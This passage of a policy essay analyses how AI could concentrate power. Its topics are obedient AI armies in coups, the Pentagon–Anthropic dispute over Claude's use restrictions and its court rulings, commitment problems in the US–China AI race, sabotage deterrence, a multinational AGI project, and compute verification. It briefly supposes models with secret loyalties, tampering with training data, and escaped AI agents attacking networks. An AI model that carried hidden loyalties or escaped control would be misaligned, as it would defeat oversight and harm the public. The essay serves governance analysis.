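Automation would remove this check unless somebody deliberately built a replacement. Suppose a coup fails if any one of ten commanders refuses an order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

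1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If all ten units ran copies of one AI system, they would all make the same choice, and the chance would fall to 10%. With three independently built systems it would be about 27%. This is one reason to follow Forethought's advice that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

Real officers influence one another, so their refusals are not independent. A machine built to refuse might also do so sooner than Kwak, who balked only after sending his troops to the Assembly. But a leader like Yoon would want to buy obedient machines.

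### How power could concentrate without a coup

Hadshar argues in *Extreme Power Concentration* (2025), written for 80,000 Hours, that democracy could lose most of its substance even if elections continued and nobody seized power illegally. If AI did most of the work, income would go to the people who owned it, and everyone else would lose the bargaining power they have because their work is needed. People might also find it harder to understand what was happening to them and organise against it, particularly if they got their information from AI that a few companies controlled.

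*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, similarly argues that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that taxed a few AI companies and replaced its soldiers with machines could neglect the public with little harm to itself.

There is some historical evidence that pressure from ordinary people helps bring about democracy. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites often extended the vote because they feared revolution. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig found in *Who Revolts?* (2019) that protest movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes were especially likely to bring about democracy. Automation would weaken both groups, as it would have weakened the Polish shipyard strikers.

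The closest modern parallel is the oil state, whose government can fund itself from an industry that employs few people. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was already a secure democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

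Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This is encouraging, because AI would also arrive in countries that are already democratic. But Norway still needs most of its people's work, and their taxes still fund much of the government. No democracy has ever been able to run its government and economy without its people, so the oil states can only suggest what would happen to one that could.

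### The condition of American democracy

The United States is less democratic than it was when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their 2024 essays, according to the two best-known annual ratings.

V-Dem asks thousands of experts to assess countries' institutions and combines their answers into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. In its 2026 report, which covers 2025, the American score fell by 24% in one year, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st. V-Dem no longer classed the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. It still classed the country as an electoral democracy, because the decline was more in civil liberties and checks on the president than in elections.

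Freedom House, an American organisation that receives much of its funding from governments, gives countries up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. It gave the United States 94 points in 2010, 84 for 2024 and 81 for 2025, and still classes the country as free. The latest fall is less than 4%, so the two organisations agree on the direction of the change but differ greatly on its size.

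In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs than expert ratings, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade. They suggest that experts who read constantly about democratic decline may have begun to mark countries more harshly, which would make their ratings exaggerate the decline. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that don't show up in simple counts, for example by putting pressure on judges or journalists while still holding elections.

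Both sides are partly right about the United States. A panel of academics, few of whom support Trump, might well overstate the damage his administration has done. But an executive coup begins with the kind of pressure that counts of lost elections would miss. The ratings don't show whether the decline will continue, but they make it harder to assume the fourth premise of the democratic lead argument, that the democracy would stay democratic, without defending it.

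### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democratic governments should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda always unacceptable. He thought fully autonomous weapons could have legitimate defensive uses but needed strict safeguards, because they could let a very small number of people control an army. When he published this in January 2026, his company was already arguing with the US government about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

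The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

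Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet conduct it reliably, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, it argued that AI had made things possible that legislators had not considered when they wrote the existing laws. For instance, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough staff to study such records for the whole population, but AI could combine them into a file on every American without anyone breaking the law.

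On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the model without the restrictions.

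Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that companies that did business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, was still negotiating a contract the following morning, and told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about the latest draft.

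The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the raid that captured Maduro. Michael wrote that the question made the Pentagon doubt whether Claude would keep working when it was needed. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. Amodei's rule is about what a democracy becomes at home, so a company could follow it and still help its government attack other countries.

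### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic challenged each one in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on most of the case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

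| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Law on military procurement that grew out of a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
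| Anthropic's control over Claude | Cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | Trains its restrictions into the model |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and it argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but objected to the wider punishment, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

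In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, which he said "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He noted that restrictions inside Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. Lin had considered one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and gave it little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

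Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion, because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The second designation is still in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the Pentagon's rapid switch to other suppliers. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured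 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Many agencies cut Anthropic off after Trump's order, but parts of the government were soon dealing with the company again. In April, White House officials talked to Amodei about working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, and press reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely united about the company.

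### Who should limit the government's AI

In the dispute, an elected government tried to cripple a company that would not help it with two uses of AI, one of which Amodei considers a mark of autocracy. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans, and it may have wanted only to avoid arguing with a supplier about what the law already governed. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the administration's own lawyers had approved the attacks on suspected drug boats. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

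Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) argues more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because Americans did not elect Amodei, and an executive who could switch off an army's AI during a war would hold the sort of power that worries Forethought. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei himself lists AI companies among the possible threats to freedom.

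In this case, though, the company had very little power. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Having several suppliers makes a coup harder if each system can refuse independently, but it also lets a government look for the supplier with the fewest objections.

The Washington ruling is another problem for the proposed safeguards. Forethought wants developers to write rules against coups into their government contracts and to train their models to follow the law. It also wants auditors to search models for secret loyalties, and companies to have security strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering with models. Contract terms are weak because a government can demand their removal, as the Pentagon did, and punish a company that refuses. Training a model to refuse is stronger,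 but the majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions as part of the reason for excluding it. On that reading, a more reliable safeguard is easier for the government to call a supply chain risk.

Congress could resolve much of this by setting the limits itself. It could prohibit AI surveillance of the whole population, including surveillance that uses purchased data, and protect suppliers whose models refuse illegal orders. It could also adopt Forethought's proposals that government AI never serve a political party's interests and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Having elected legislators write these rules would answer Thayer's objection. The rules would also bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching companies.

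### What the midterms and the AI bills show

People who trust American institutions can point out that Trump's party lost both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. A government that had already escaped democratic control would not have let that happen. American democracy thus passed the sort of test that Little and Meng prefer.

Courts have also ruled against the president on important matters. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into the Chicago area over the governor's objection while the case continued, and in February 2026 it struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. Federalism also limits the president, because the states run elections and no president can direct the count. Journalists reported Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon while the two were still negotiating, so the public knew about it before the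 government acted.

Democracies can also recover. In 2023 Polish voters ended eight years of rule by the Law and Justice party, even though it had taken control of the constitutional court and public television. But a government with a decisive strategic advantage could irreversibly harm the rest of the world, or its own voters, before those voters had a chance to remove it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three major AI proposals in Congress, none of which has passed. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

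The bills could reduce the danger from executives, because evaluators inside a company might discover a secret loyalty before it spread. They would do much less about a president. The Commerce Department answers to him, and an official with the power to block dangerous models could also threaten to block a safe one until its maker drops a restriction the White House dislikes. The events of February 2026 make it easy to imagine a government trying this.

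The midterms tested whether voters could replace legislators. They too left unresolved the harder questions of whether a president would leave office or obey a Congress that opposed him. Before the midterms, the war with Iran had continued after both chambers voted to end it.

The elections also took place in a country where people still do most of the government's work. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and pressed Vice-President Mike Pence not to accept the national result. Both men refused, although they were Republicans who had wanted him to win.

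## Whether other states could trust a promise of restraint

Even if the United States stayed democratic and its leaders sincerely intended to leave other countries alone, other governments would have to decide whether to let it gain a decisive advantage before they could see how it used one. If they trusted it and were wrong, they might never be able to resist. An American government could therefore promise restraint sincerely and still be attacked by a rival that did not believe the promise.

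### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer to settle on roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which is that it is hard to believe a promise that its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break. A state growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but nothing prevents it from demanding more later.

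Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The rising state could offer its rival concessions to keep the peace, but only out of what it has now. If the rival expects to lose more than that from a large, rapid shift in power, it does better to fight before the shift happens.

Suppose that everything the leader in AI and its rival are competing for is worth 1. If the rival sabotages the leader's AI now, it keeps 0.25 after paying the costs. If it waits, the leader promises it 0.35, but it gets nothing if the leader breaks the promise. Let *q* be the chance that the leader keeps its word. Waiting is better for the rival only if

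0.35*q* > 0.25

which is true when *q* is above about 71%. A rival that thought the leader 70% likely to keep its word would attack, even though both sides would have done better under the deal.

| Change to the example | Trust the rival needs before it will wait |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| The leader promises 0.50 instead of 0.35 | 50% |
| Sabotage leaves the rival with only 0.15 | 43% |
| The rival can keep 0.20 even if the leader breaks its promise | 33% |
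| The rival can keep 0.25 or more whatever the leader does | None |

A bigger offer helps less than the table suggests, because the more the leader promises to give up, the more it would gain by cheating. The surest remedy is to leave the rival something it could keep even if the leader broke its promise. But the leader would then no longer have a decisive strategic advantage.

Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is badly timed for the same reason. The United States would offer it to China once an American victory was clear, when China would have the least time left to stop the United States and would be least able to hold it to its word.

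Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies make more believable promises than autocracies, because foreigners can follow their debates and because legislatures and courts make it harder for leaders to reverse course. He was mainly explaining why democracies keep the peace with one another, and America's record with its adversaries is mixed. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Each had inherited the agreement he left, and a permanent promise of restraint would have to bind dozens of presidents who had not made it. Openness can also alarm a rival, since Chinese officials can read Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from the inside.

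### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to monopolise advanced AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would have two motives for sabotage. It would be at the leader's mercy if the leader controlled a superintelligent system, and everyone would be in danger if the leader lost control of that system. A promise of restraint does not reduce the risk of losing control, so even a rival that trusted the leader completely might attack.

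The attacks could start small. Spies could read a laboratory's internal messages, and insiders could tamper with its training data. Hackers could make a training run produce a disappointing model, which engineers might blame on ordinary bugs. If that failed, a rival state could attack the power supply or cooling of a data centre or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Putting data centres underground would not solve the problem, because building them there would take three to five times as long and the rival could interfere during construction.

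Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore oppose a US congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily find the site, and they doubt that China would wait quietly for the result. To make the standoff safer, they would instead have governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. If this worked, no democracy could gain decisive superiority without its rivals' consent.

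The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and partly invisible, so a government might strike years too early or a month too late. The United States has many AI companies and data centres. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller argues that a few small attacks would not cripple an industry that large, while a large attack would risk war with a nuclear power. Small attacks are also hard to trace, so threats of retaliation may not prevent them. The result could be constant low-level sabotage, and each incident could escalate.

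China may not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research that Chinese spies were hoping to steal.

In the same collection, Fearon makes the more basic objection that AGI will not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI produced a perfect missile defence, a weaker country could still smuggle warheads into its enemy's cities or deliver them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences.

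If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival could keep much of what it has even if the leading country broke its promise, so it would have less reason to attack. That is reassuring about China and Russia, but Fearon may be wrong about what superintelligence could do. Mueller also points out that peace depends on what political leaders believe, so a Chinese government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he notes that AI companies seeking investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

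### A model of the US–China race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In its simplest model, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other does, each country gets one more point by choosing sabotage, so both choose it and end up with 2 points instead of 3.

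Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds of play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is discouraging because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheats later. But a country that expects one breakthrough to end the contest has less reason to fear that punishment.

Root finds that cooperation may become possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage makes a disaster more likely and so costs each country 2. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a country that expects sabotage from the other should still sabotage it in return, since it would get 0 instead of −1. Each will cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely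 to cooperate. A shared danger therefore makes cooperation reasonable only if the two governments trust each other at least moderately.

### An AGI project run by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the board would control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Everyone else would regain power only if the board chose to give it back.

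Forethought says it holds its recommendations weakly and considered only this one scenario in making them. It prefers a project run by governments to one run by a company, because corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power and a chief executive could become a dictator. It also prefers several governments to one, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. This matters more now that the leading democracy's own institutions are under strain.

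Membership would be limited to democracies. Forethought gives three reasons, and starts with the one it considers least controversial:

- The United States would have to give up too much power in a worldwide democratic project. Pressing for one might persuade Washington to go ahead alone.
- Admitting every country would add less than it seems. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by roughly ten. Most beings whose interests matter, including future people, would have no vote in either case.
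- A worldwide body might be more likely to turn authoritarian. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of people thought it would be good for their country to have a strong leader or the armed forces in charge. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, 31% did.

The survey is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. Its questions were about people's own countries, not about who should control AGI, and 31% is a large minority. The stronger reason to worry about a worldwide body is that governments would cast the votes. If votes were allocated by population, autocratic rulers would hold nearly three-quarters of them by V-Dem's count, and more than half even if India counted as a democracy.

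Votes protect the people who have them, as well as bringing more moral views into a decision. The argument about numbers is mainly about the added views, and the billionth person probably does add less than the second. But an Egyptian gains little from the variety of opinion inside the coalition if all its members want something from Egypt. Most of humanity would remain outside the coalition and depend on its goodwill for safety, as people do under Pettit's kindly master.

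Although members of a coalition would be safer from one another, outsiders might find the coalition harder to resist than a single leading state. Forethought observes that other countries could restrain a single leader by threatening war or by refusing to sell it essential parts for making chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would not face the second threat, and it would have fewer potential enemies.

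The United States would also have to agree to join. Forethought would give each member a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by size. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote, a government could take over by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed votes prevent this, but Forethought concedes that they could become very unfair as populations changed. Even on generous terms, an American president who expected to win alone would have little reason to share control, so allies would have to bargain while American companies still needed the allies' machines and factories.

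### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought wants the project's rules to expire after a set number of years, so that members have to negotiate new ones. It expects people to design better institutions once they have had time to think and have AGI to help them. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements. An American company, Comsat, held about 61% of the votes, but on important matters it also needed the support of partners holding at least another 12.5%. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40% of the votes on the board. The United States accepted limits while it led the technology and then gave up its majority, though about three years later than the interim agreement had planned.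 The rule requiring partners' support would be especially useful in an AGI project, because weighted votes alone would not restrain a member that held most of them.

But the United States needed those partners, because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations and telephone networks in their own countries. A state whose AGI could replace whatever its partners supplied would negotiate from a much stronger position, and might prefer not to negotiate. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until members agreed on permanent ones, and a similar provision would let the largest member of an AGI project keep its advantage by stalling. If the interim rules instead expired on a set date and control then returned to all the members jointly, the largest member would have a reason to reach an agreement, unless it simply ignored the date.

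The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it helped found a rival satellite network, Intersputnik. Two projects racing to build superintelligence might not be able to coexist peacefully the way two satellite networks could.

### Guarantees for countries outside

Forethought thinks an AGI project should give outsiders major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that it will not violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the models, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the data centres. The facilitators of the Intelligence Rising games came to a similar view about guaranteeing autonomy after watching players take such actions. Making the assurances credible is the hardest part, and Forethought does not explain how to do it.

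Written guarantees have a poor record when nobody enforces them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Russia was an autocracy, but no court or army could have made a democracy with a decisive advantage keep a similar promise.

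Benefits that nobody can take back would do more to calm an outsider's fear that the project will misbehave than benefits the project could withdraw. A country that already had its own chips, hardened computer networks and the designs for new medicines would lose less if the project turned against it. Mueller thinks rewards usually work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well, but that arrangement gives the project power over the outsider. The drawback of permanent benefits, as Mueller says of sharing technology generally, is that they could make a hostile government better able to attack.

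Mueller also considers an odder form of reassurance, in which the United States would deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack so that other countries could punish it for breaking its word. This would be difficult to arrange with so many private data centres, and few American politicians would vote for it. A coalition might achieve something similar more easily. Mueller suggests that even a group without China could reassure Beijing if the Chinese government expected America's allies to moderate American behaviour. Most allies could do little about the war with Iran, however, so Beijing would probably want them to hold a formal veto.

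### Limits that inspectors can check

Inspectors can count a country's chips, even though they cannot see whether its government intends to keep a promise. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes how a country could account for its computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. If inspectors knew where the chips were and what most of them had been used for, they could keep "dark compute", Brundage's term for computing power nobody can account for, at an acceptable level. He thinks this is feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones.

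A small share of chips that inspectors couldn't account for could become more dangerous over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a project that required all of a country's chips today would require only 5% of them in a little over four years. The limits would have to tighten as research advanced, and inspectors would need some way to monitor the research itself.

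In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, so cheating is easy to disguise, and inspections thorough enough to catch it would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This might make later limits easier to negotiate, but members would have to refrain from secretly using civilian systems for war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative. Each side would also have to trust the inspector and whoever built it.

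In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Hal Brands argues that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it must get serious about ensuring that China reciprocates. Verified limits are the most direct way to do so, and they avoid a difficulty in the Baruch Plan if they bind both countries from the start. With such limits, each government needs to trust only that inspectors would discover an attempt at dominance early enough for it to respond, rather than trust that a dominant state will behave well.

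### Keeping a balance of power

Governments could also rely on several states remaining strong enough to protect themselves. Those states would need secure nuclear forces, good cyber defences and enough AI to avoid falling too far behind. The leading state would not have to promise restraint, because each rival could keep enough strength to deter it from attacking.

A balance of power would leave the people of China and Russia under their present rulers, and it might produce the world of repressive blocs that Amodei fears. It would also do little for countries too weak to defend themselves. China's power did not protect Venezuela or Iran in 2026. If every major state had to keep up in AI, all would feel pressure to neglect safety, so a balance of power would work better with verified limits.

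Fearon also argues that if AGI really could provide godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them.

### US–China talks in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. Their governments had just held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of another exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree*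 (2026) adds that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications.

In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expects them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

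Trump and Xi met for a third time at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. They were far apart on international rules for AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, however, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

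If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick and honest warning through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word for it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message.

The agreement on military decisions is even harder to check. A software update could let a drone fire without an officer's permission, and the drone would look the same from outside. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour, with less than a minute for each, would also count as "involved" in every decision. Exchanging testing methods is more promising, because inspectors would eventually need tests that both countries accepted. So far the governments have discussed describing their methods to each other, but neither has offered to let the other test its models.

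Mueller warns that when a government's actions and words conflict, foreigners believe the actions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already testing improved relations with China the day after Trump and Xi's summit. The two leaders will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. To make restraint checkable, they would have to agree on something inspectors could count, such as the chips in each country's largest data centres.
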